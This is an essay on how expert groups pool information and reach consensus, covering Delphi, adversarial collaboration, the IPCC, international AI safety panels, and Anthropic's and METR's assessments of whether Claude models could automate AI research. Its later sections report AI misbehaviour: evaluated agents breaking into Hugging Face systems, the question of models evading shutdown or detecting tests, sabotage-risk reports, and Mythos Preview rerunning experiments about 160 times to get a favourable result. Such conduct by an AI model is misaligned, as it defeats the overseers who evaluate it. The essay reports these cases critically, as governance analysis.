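All this assumes that experts share what they know in discussion. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found that group members often don't. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, and B and C had four each. Each candidate also had four bad points.

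In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of A's good ones, a different two for each member, so A looked weak to each of them. Together the four members still had all the information, and Stasser and Titus had warned everyone that the others might have different information. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information. Where most members had initially preferred B, discussion increased B's support from 61% to 75%.

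This is partly because a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning it, it comes up 30% of the time when one of the four knows it and 76% of the time when all four do. People also tend to mention facts that favour the choice they already prefer.

Later researchers have confirmed the effect many times. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups discussed shared facts much more than unique ones and were much less likely to find the right answer when information was scattered among members. Paying people to choose well doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid participants for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still found that candidate less often than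 they would have by guessing.

A recent experiment is more encouraging about discussion, though it found the same weakness. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups tasks such as choosing an evacuation site, where only one person knew that the river was almost level with a bridge and only one other knew that a dam was about to release water. Accuracy among human participants rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, but people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%. Groups of AI agents, tested across 15 models and a larger set of tasks, reached 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

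The shared facts in these artificial tasks are chosen to point to the wrong answer, so the failure rates don't carry over to a real panel. Colleagues may also do better than strangers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify a suspect in a criminal case. Groups containing people who knew each other did best when key clues were scattered, while strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. But a company that restricts who may see which results creates the conditions in which these failures occur. Everyone at Larkfield's meeting knows the score of 22 out of 40, but perhaps only one engineer knows that the solutions to six of those tasks were already on a public website. If the group spends an hour discussing the score, the meeting may end before that engineer speaks. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the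 quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information it discussed, so a chair could reasonably start by asking each person for something the others probably haven't seen.

### Should experts aim for consensus?

*When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013) argues that outsiders should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it, because researchers can also agree when they share a bias or are fighting a common enemy. The paper gives three conditions under which knowledge is likely to be the best explanation. First, the experts mean the same things by their terms and accept the same standards of evidence. Second, several different lines of evidence appear to support the claim. Third, the experts come from varied social backgrounds, which makes a common interest or prejudice a less plausible explanation.

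Claims about AI meet these conditions unevenly. A machine-checked proof hardly needs to meet them, because anyone can run the checker. A claim that a model can find software flaws meets them fairly well if several organisations have tested it in different ways. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion meet them poorly, because experts disagree about what terms such as AGI mean, much of the evidence comes from AI companies, and the people most convinced often work there. The forecasts could still be right, but a long list of signatures from those companies is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests.

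Solomon (2001) argues in *Consensus in Science* that consensus has no special status, because science has often progressed without it. This seems too strong. The historical cases show that scientists can make progress while they disagree, but agreement could still be good evidence when it comes from independent work.

Experts can make consensus weaker evidence by trying too hard to reach it, even if it is good evidence when it arises by itself. Beatty and Moore (2010) argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* that demanding unanimity harms both deliberation and transparency. They think a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, and that discussion improves when a minority is too serious for the majority to dismiss. Experts can still speak as a group through what Beatty and Moore call "deliberative acceptance", in which members, including those who would have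 decided otherwise, let a position stand as the group's because they accept how the group reached it.

Readers may mistake this acceptance for belief. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty, 2006) describes such a case, in which scientists had to settle a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They worried about their credibility and authority, and weighed the advantages of presenting a united position against those of reporting accurately how far they disagreed. An AI panel or company faces the same temptation to hide disagreement, particularly if it expects opponents to quote any dissent as proof that nobody knows anything. But hiding dissent is risky, because a leaked disagreement looks worse than a published one. Deliberative acceptance is probably the best that a large and varied panel can achieve, but it is honest only if the panel explains what its members have and haven't accepted.

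Dang (2019), in *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?*, argues that co-authors can be justified in asserting a claim while disagreeing about why it is true, as long as their disagreement is justified. Having different reasons can even be an advantage. If one author trusts the benchmark results and another trusts interviews with engineers, an error in the benchmark won't mislead both.

But the discursive dilemma also works in reverse, because a group can agree on a conclusion while most of its members reject each reason for it. Three people might all sign the sentence "this model is too dangerous to release" when one fears cyberattacks, one fears biological weapons and one fears that the model will escape human control, and each considers the other two fears baseless. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who each find all three dangers plausible,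 but the published sentence is the same in both cases.

Readers could tell the difference if the statement listed the reasons and how many signatories accept each one. In the related case of a group that fails to reach consensus, Dang argues in *Minority Reports* (2023) that scientists shouldn't report only the majority's view, because that can obscure the reasoning and evidence behind it. Three signatories could list their reasons in a few lines, but a thousand would have to be surveyed, and the organisers would have to be willing to publish an awkward result.

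## Which procedures help experts reach a shared position?

A group that wants to agree has to decide who drafts the text, who may change it, and when each member learns what the others think. The timing matters because if a senior researcher announces an estimate at the start of a meeting, the others may move towards it before they have worked out their own.

### Delphi: anonymous estimates in rounds

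The Delphi method avoids this by keeping the experts apart. It comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation founded after the Second World War to work on defence, where, as McKiernan (2007) recounts, the limits of probabilistic forecasting soon became apparent. A typical study has four steps:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and the experts answer privately.
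2. The facilitator sends back a summary of the answers, usually the median and the spread, sometimes with anonymous reasons.
3. Each expert keeps or revises the first answer.
4. The group repeats this until the answers stop changing much, often after two or three rounds, and the median or average of the last round becomes the group's answer.

In the Delphi method, the experts never meet, so they depend on the facilitator to pass on whatever matters. The method's success depends heavily on how well the facilitator does this, according to *The Delphi method* in the OTexts forecasting textbook.

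Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Compared with averaging the estimates of people who had exchanged no information, Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

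This is decent evidence that Delphi improves on an unstructured meeting, but it's weaker than the score suggests, because a count of wins ignores their size and there were only eight comparisons with discussion groups. Rowe and Wright also point out that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs in important ways from the original idea. The journal's *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* adds that there are few validation studies, and that these often omit the relevant conditions.

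A later experiment found a smaller advantage. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011), 227 people estimated ten percentages in groups that each used one of the four methods. The methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight.

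Estimates in a Delphi study usually move closer together from round to round, but this doesn't necessarily mean they are improving. People may also move because they dislike being the odd one out, even when they are anonymous. Rowe and Wright (1996) varied what participants learned between rounds. Some saw the group's figures, some saw other people's reasons, and some answered again without new information. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to make the forecasts more accurate. The other participants' forecasts did not get closer to the truth.

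For example, seven researchers at Larkfield, where the model finished 22 of 40 tasks, might estimate what percentage of similar new tasks it would finish. Six of them answer between 50% and 60%, and the seventh, an engineer, answers 40%. The median is 55%. If the facilitator reports only the median, the engineer may give in and write 50%. That would halve the spread and leave the median at 55%, but nobody would have learned anything. If the facilitator also passes on the engineer's reason, the other researchers learn that six of the 40 tasks had published solutions. If the model finished all six, it finished only 16 of the remaining 34, or 47%, which gives the others a reason to lower their estimates.

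A group can guard against false convergence by publishing the first-round answers beside the final ones and asking participants who changed their answers to explain why. Even then, the final answers are not independent of one another, and neither are those in the survey of 272 experts on AI risks.

The Delphi method works well for questions with numerical answers. It is much less useful for agreeing on a paragraph of text, because anonymous participants can't easily negotiate wording. It also does little for experts who have already heard the other side's reasons and rejected them.

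### Adversarial collaboration: opponents look for what would change their minds

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about a question investigate it together, usually after agreeing on what would count as evidence. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes one with 22 participants, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute wanted to find out why specialists and generalist forecasters had given very different estimates of the main risks to humanity in a forecasting tournament it ran in the summer of 2022.

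In a Forecasting Research Institute study, specialists concerned about AI and sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, spent two months reading and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median concerned participant put it at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. A useful crux had to have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that answering one of the top cruxes could be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

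Percentage points understate the change in small probabilities here. A sceptic who moved from 0.12% to 1.2% would have raised their estimate tenfold but closed the gap by only about one point. That tenfold increase could matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Part of the dispute was about timing. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the concerned group's median probability of severe harm from AI, such as extinction or a large fall in population, was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlights this result, which suggests that the sceptics doubted the speed of change more than they doubted that AI could cause harm.

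The rest of the disagreement seems to come from how people reason about unprecedented events. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a similar failure to persuade in the 2022 tournament as a dispute over whether to start from what is unusual about AI or from how often new technologies have led to catastrophe. No short-term event settles which starting point is right. The participants had also heard one another's arguments at length, so they can't have kept disagreeing simply because nobody had explained the other side.

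These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, since the participants made them before AI agents could do much useful work. The sceptics were too cautious about the pace of progress. A 2025 follow-up to the tournament, which You On AI also reports, found that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems later achieved. METR's 2026 finding about small rogue deployments inside AI companies partly supports a "yes" on the METR crux. The institute could usefully ask the same 22 people whether they have changed their estimates by as much as they said they would.

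The method has worked somewhat better in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried it. In about 34% of the answers, scholars described some change of belief, in 24% they described none, and in 41% they said it was complicated. Some of them had run new studies together, whereas the AI participants were arguing about a century that was mostly still to come. The scholars may also have overstated how much they changed their minds, because researchers like to think of themselves as open-minded.

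The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the AI project as an exploration of the method's limits, which seems right. A group containing both camps shouldn't expect to agree on the probability of catastrophe, but it could probably sign a list of observations that would change each side's views. Such a list would tell the public more than a vague sentence that everyone can accept.

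### The climate panel: many reviewers and a government veto

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces the best-known shared position in science by summarising published research. Its member governments agree on an outline and nominate authors, and hundreds of scientists write the report. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors attend and can object to wording that their chapters do not support.

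The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses defined terms to state how probable its findings are. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects how much evidence there is and how far it agrees. The probability terms help a group agree because an author who thinks the probability is 70% and another who thinks it is 88% can both accept "likely". Readers can't see that difference, but they still learn more than they would from an undefined "may". An AI panel would do better to use such a scale than to write "AI agents could soon complete tasks that take weeks".

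The best-known criticism of the procedure concerns the panel's 2007 projections of sea-level rise. For the warmest scenario, the panel projected a rise of 26 to 59 cm by the 2090s. RealClimate (2007), a website run by climate scientists, explained how the best estimate was put together, roughly as follows:

28 cm (expansion of warmer water) + 12 cm (glaciers) − 3 cm (ice sheets) + about 3 cm (faster ice flow) ≈ 40 cm

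The ice sheets have a minus sign because the panel assumed that Antarctica would gain more ice than Greenland lost. The last term was the problem, because some ice was sliding into the sea faster than before and scientists could not yet model why. They estimated that this had added between 0 and 0.7 mm a year to sea level from 1993 to 2003, and the projections assumed the same rate until the end of the century. At that rate, the ice would add at most about 7 cm over a hundred years, but the sea could rise much further if the flow kept accelerating.

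Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that emphasizing consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, which policymakers then fix in their minds as numbers. They thought that, with the basic science established, governments now needed to hear just as much about the extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or play down. Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to *Climate scientist questions consensus process* in IEEE Spectrum, authors sometimes omit hotly debated items to get their main points across.

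*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply in the same journal, called several of these statements misleading. In particular, it rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk. The panel had written in its summary that it could not exclude larger values and knew too little about ice flow to give an upper bound, so it hadn't hidden the danger. But somebody who remembers one thing from the summary will probably remember 59 cm, so Oppenheimer's point about anchoring still holds.

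In 2013 the IPCC's next assessment gave a likely range of 52 to 98 cm by 2100 for its highest-emissions scenario. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, took this revision and a new study as signs that the earlier projections had been too conservative. It's less clear that consensus was to blame, because scientists in 2007 had no good model of ice flow, and a single author with the same evidence might have been just as conservative.

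In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and moderation, a cause that lies deeper than any committee's rules. They discussed several effects of warming that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had underestimated. Hansen (2007) suspected that professional rewards also encourage caution. After a 1978 warning that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate, Hansen noticed that scientists who called it alarmist seemed to gain authority, and that those who preached caution seemed to have more success winning research funds.

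Hansen's evidence is one scientist's impression. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that scientists sometimes overestimate too, and their examples are a selection, so they do not show the average error. Still, understatement is a plausible risk for any group that worries about its reputation. AI experts in LEAP have also underestimated capabilities, but they answered separately and never had to agree on a text. Negotiating a panel's wording may add to the caution its members already have as individuals.

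Government approval seems to give the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) political weight. Reuters reports in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) that the panel's findings have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades. But each assessment takes five to seven years, and member governments have disagreed since 2024 about when to publish the next one. Some want the reports before UN climate talks in 2028. Others, including India and Saudi Arabia, want more time so that scientists from poorer countries can contribute properly.

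*Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that governments meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a schedule for the IPCC's reports. They had not yet begun to debate the findings. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors then said in an open letter that they would keep working, according to *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock* (UA.News). AI models can be out of date within months, so a veto over the schedule alone could make a report on AI useless.

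### AI reports that governments cannot block

The two large international reports on AI give governments a much weaker role. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had a writing team of over 30 people. Subject specialists reviewed early drafts, and a combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and the nominated advisers. The writers used the comments "where appropriate". The advisers could give only technical feedback, and Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for the text.

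Governments and the AI companies on the list of reviewers can complain about a finding they dislike, but they can't stop its publication. The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings, so none has to explain itself when it ignores them. The ban on policy recommendations helps keep this arrangement stable, because officials have less reason to fight over the wording when they aren't being asked to do anything.

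The report also takes less time to produce than the climate panel's. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication, and the team issued two shorter updates in between. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the second as *Second key update* (2025). Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, which presumably saved time too. They drew on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to cover the future of AI. Using such sources can let a report present a range of expert opinion without requiring its writers to agree on when advances will happen.

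Governments choose the members of the United Nations' AI panel, but the General Assembly resolution that set its rules, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has no clause letting governments approve or amend the panel's assessments. By contrast, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal would have let the advisory council change the wording by a two-thirds vote. Members of the UN panel serve for three years, no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and one co-chair must come from a developing country. The panel reports on opportunities as well as risks and leaves out military uses.

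Political disagreement arose instead over the panel's appointment. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly confirmed them by 117 votes to 2, as Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. The Inquirer reported that an American delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. Tony Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that governments want assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from politics to be credible, and that institutions that lose this balance tend to decline.

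The United Nations panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online. It dealt with disagreement partly by listing questions on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", such as whether AI's help with individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies. This is more honest than a vague compromise. But the list doesn't show which members favour which answers, or why, and critics have already objected that the panel smoothed over its disagreements.

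The panel's first thematic brief, in September, examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Separating the two makes joint publication easier, because members who disagree about the future can still agree on what happened. The press release was less restrained and included the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

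Members also differed in tone when they spoke for themselves. On the day the brief appeared, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that experts still disagree about what one can plausibly extrapolate from the evidence. The two remarks are compatible, but Barral was warning against exaggeration, while Bengio was asking for an open discussion of how severe the risks are.

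A panel that is independent of governments may still have ties to other interested parties. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and to keep the information up to date, but it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Publishing them would be an easy improvement, because readers could then decide whether, for example, a DeepMind executive who helps assess an incident at OpenAI brings useful expertise or poses a problem.

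### Statements from invited meetings

Organisers who want agreement quickly can choose whom to invite. In May 2026 Singapore hosted a two-day meeting on AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, reports the outcome. It lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei, all in their individual capacities. A steering committee oversaw the work, and a few lead writers drafted the paper.

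American and Chinese companies could appear on the same list partly because the text covers research priorities and is, in its own words, "not a policy document". It argues that agreeing on where research should go benefits every party with little or no harm to its competitive position, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. For example, a company can agree that AI agents need better tests without having to delay a product.

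The weakness of such a list is that it can grow until everyone is content. The Singapore text covers risk assessment, developing safer systems, control and societal resilience, with many priorities under each heading. But its summary singles out a few as critical, including safety for models that anyone can download and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. If each contributor had ranked the priorities privately, as in the Delphi method, readers could also see how much support each one had.

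The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, go further and make recommendations. They have produced statements from Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025, all listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The Shanghai meeting lasted four days. In Beijing the participants called for "red lines" against, among other things, AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they asked states to prepare for emergencies and support research on verifying safety claims, according to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes their proposal that developers demonstrate to their own governments that their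 systems will not cross the red lines.

The AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed could not agree on red lines, but the scientists in Beijing did, probably because they, like the summit attendees, already took extreme risks seriously enough to come. Their statement isn't wrong for that reason, and agreement between scientists from rival countries is valuable because national interest can't easily explain it. But the statement is evidence of what worried senior scientists think, and a government that reads it as the opinion of the whole field will be misled.

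These efforts also involved some of the same people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the Singapore steering committee. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also sat on that committee and were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the Singapore document's lead writers, had also worked on that report. When these documents agree, they therefore amount to fewer than three independent sources.

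### Choosing a procedure

None of these procedures is fast, independent and fair to minority views at once, but a group can combine parts of several. Members could first give their estimates and reasons privately, as in Delphi, and a small team could use the results to write a draft. Outsiders could then comment on the draft without a veto, as they do on the International AI Safety Report, and members who still disagree could list what would change their minds. Collecting the private estimates takes only a few weeks and records what people thought before anyone pressured them.

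| Procedure | Speed | Independence | Treatment of minority views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Weeks to months | Experts answer privately, but the facilitator controls the questions and the feedback | Visible if the facilitator publishes the spread and the reasons, lost if only the median appears |
| Adversarial collaboration on AI risk | Two months of work, with results the following year | Both camps take part, and neither has to give way | Each camp's estimates appear separately |
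| Climate panel | Five to seven years | Scientists write, but governments must approve the summary and the timetable | Ranges and confidence terms express doubt, though extreme possibilities may get little attention |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year, with shorter updates | Writers and chair decide, while governments and companies only comment | The rules for the first edition allowed advisers' dissent in footnotes or an appendix |
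| UN panel on AI | About three months for the preliminary report | Governments appoint the members but do not approve the text | A general notice that members need not endorse every point, plus a list of open questions |
| Singapore Consensus | About two months from meeting to publication | Organisers choose the guests, who include company staff | Contributors take part as individuals, and disputed policy stays out |
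| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Meetings of a few days | Organisers choose the guests, who are senior scientists from rival countries | Many sceptics are probably not in the room |

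## How does an AI company settle what its own model can do?

An AI company deciding what to say publicly about its own model has access to the model, the test results and the people who use the model every day, and a senior employee can settle disagreements. But the company also sells the model, and its safety policy may require costly safeguards if it reaches certain conclusions. The best public record of how a company reaches such a conclusion concerns Anthropic's February 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

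Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to capability thresholds, one of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to explain in detail how the model might pursue harmful goals and how the company had reduced that risk to an acceptable level. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) said on 10 February that the model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out now took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so the finding mattered less than the policy alone suggests.

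### Tests that no longer helped

Anthropic had earlier relied on "rule-out" tests, sets of tasks that a model would have to manage before it could replace a researcher. Failing them is good evidence that a model isn't ready, but passing them proves little because a researcher's job includes much that no test covers. Once models pass nearly all the tasks, the test is "saturated" and can no longer rule anything out.

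Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top of the scale on most tasks in one internal test suite. On a second suite it scored 0.613, just above 0.6, the score that the suite's designer had judged equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

So the company surveyed 16 technical employees, including some in infrastructure and maintenance as well as research. It asked whether better tools and "scaffolding" (the software around a model that lets it act on its own) had a more than 50% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Their answers were partly forecasts, because they had to imagine tools that nobody had built. Some of their experience was also with versions of the model before the final one.

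Anthropic reported that none of the participants "believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". The staff had noted that the model couldn't manage vague, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. From the staff's answers and the test results, the company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was "very low". In its summary, it called the model "far from" able to fully automate such research, but in the main text it made the weaker claim that the model was "not at (or very close to)" that point.

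### Sixteen answers and one sentence

Most of what outsiders know about the survey comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared unpublished documents. Five of the 16 employees at first chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them again and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR therefore considered the phrase "none of the participants" inaccurate. It suggested that it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer directly.

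The missing answer matters less than the change from five doubtful responses to none. It was reasonable for Anthropic to ask people what they had meant, since employees can misread surveys, but it asked only those whose answers implied a more capable model.

Suppose Larkfield surveys 16 researchers, three of whom believe that its model could replace a junior colleague. Two of those three tick the lowest box by mistake, and two of the other thirteen tick a higher one by mistake, so the survey shows three high answers, which is the correct number. Larkfield then questions only the people who gave those three answers. The two who ticked the wrong box correct themselves, and the published count falls to one. The follow-up has made the count less accurate, even though nobody lied or applied pressure.

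METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. It also objected to the design of the survey.

| What Anthropic did | Why METR objected | What METR recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Offered "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" as the lowest answer | The answer covers everything from 0% to almost 50% | An option such as "<1% chance", or any percentage |
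| Asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" | The wording could lead staff to understate the model | Neutral wording |
| Collected 16 responses | The sample is small | A larger sample, with details of how long each person had used the model |

The first objection is the most serious, because the survey could support the sentence about the threshold without supporting the sentence about risk. Anthropic had defined the threshold as a probability above 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance of automating entry-level research within three months, they would all have ticked the lowest box. Anthropic could then have written truthfully that nobody believed the model met the threshold, but nobody would call a 40% chance "very low".

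Sample size limits even the first of these. If Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and none believed that the model met the threshold, the share of all technical staff who did believe it could still plausibly be as high as p, where

(1 − p)^16 = 0.05, so p ≈ 17%

METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. That error would lead staff to overrate a model. It makes the survey a poor basis for a confident claim in either direction, though it doesn't obviously favour Anthropic's conclusion.

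### The right conclusion from the wrong evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. In February, the newsletter writer thezvi had similarly concluded in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards but that its system for making such decisions had broken down.

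METR's argument has a weakness that will matter more for later models. Months of public use can't reassure a reviewer about a model that the company keeps internal or is still deciding whether to release.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The company argued that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI systems could run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction, and that this alone could speed up AI progress enormously.

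Anthropic gave METR the supporting material on 6 March, and METR delivered its finished review on 27 April. By then Anthropic had published its system card for Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover. METR wrote two versions of the review, one for the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain changes. METR expected the company to say that one respondent had never answered directly and that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. METR recommended that readers use the original review and promised another if the corrected report differed in ways that affected its opinion.

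Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. METR disclosed that Anthropic had this power and said it wanted to limit companies to redacting sensitive information in future.

### Publishing before the reviewers agree

Anthropic had already tried publishing a claim together with objections to it. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job was to look for weaknesses in the argument. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, the two employees who wrote the internal review, signed it.

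Both teams saw unpublished evidence. METR received an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of the internal review, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees, according to METR (2025). Anthropic also asked both teams whether its redactions to the public version were justified, as Anthropic (2025) explains. Readers therefore get an opinion on the redactions from people who saw the full text, although they can't read the removed passages themselves.

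Both reviews agreed with the assessment of the overall level of risk but criticised parts of the argument. Bowman and colleagues did not accept all the criticisms, and thought that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements. They published without waiting for consensus on "potentially thorny empirical and conceptual questions" because the subject was urgent.

I'd be misleading the reader to call this a hasty decision.

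The reviewers received the main draft on 20 August, ten weeks before publication, and the teams revised it several times. By publication, Anthropic had released newer models than Claude Opus 4, the report's main subject, and waiting longer would have made the report more out of date.

Publishing the reviews also protected the reviewers' independence. When reviewers must agree on one text with the people they are reviewing, they usually give up some objections to keep others, and readers never learn which ones they dropped. Here, readers could see the claim and the criticism side by side. The exercise also led Anthropic to change some of its training methods to make its models' written reasoning easier to monitor.

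The drawback is that readers are left with disputes they can't settle. If Anthropic and METR disagree about unpublished evidence, an outsider can only decide whom to trust. Some of the disputes may have been misunderstandings that another week would have cleared up. The reviewers also had to accept many of the company's answers in good faith. On balance, publishing without waiting seems right, but this was an easy case because both teams endorsed the conclusion. If one of them had rejected it, Anthropic would have had a much stronger reason to wait.

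### A judgement that is hard to show

Two months after the Opus 4.6 finding, Anthropic had to make a similar decision about Mythos Preview. It had since changed the threshold. A model crossed the new one if it could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI assistance roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people this time. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on scaffolding. The company suspected these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as earlier numbers had, but it published them without doing so. That is an improvement, since readers can discount the answers themselves. There is also reason to doubt the method, because about as many people gave high answers for Mythos Preview as initially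 did for Opus 4.6, although the company described the newer model as a striking leap.

The decision now rested mainly on a qualitative judgement by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer rather than on the survey. The officer had talked to employees and watched how they worked. Anthropic admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", and offered examples of the model's failures instead. In one, Mythos Preview wrote a technical tutorial that still contained errors after the user had twice asked it to check the facts. In another, it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code to try to get a favourable measurement by chance. These examples make the officer's judgement easier to understand, but they can't show how often the model succeeds.

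The harder question was whether AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic's combined measure of capability had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the two periods. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the faster rise to advances by human researchers. It called what it learned from the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

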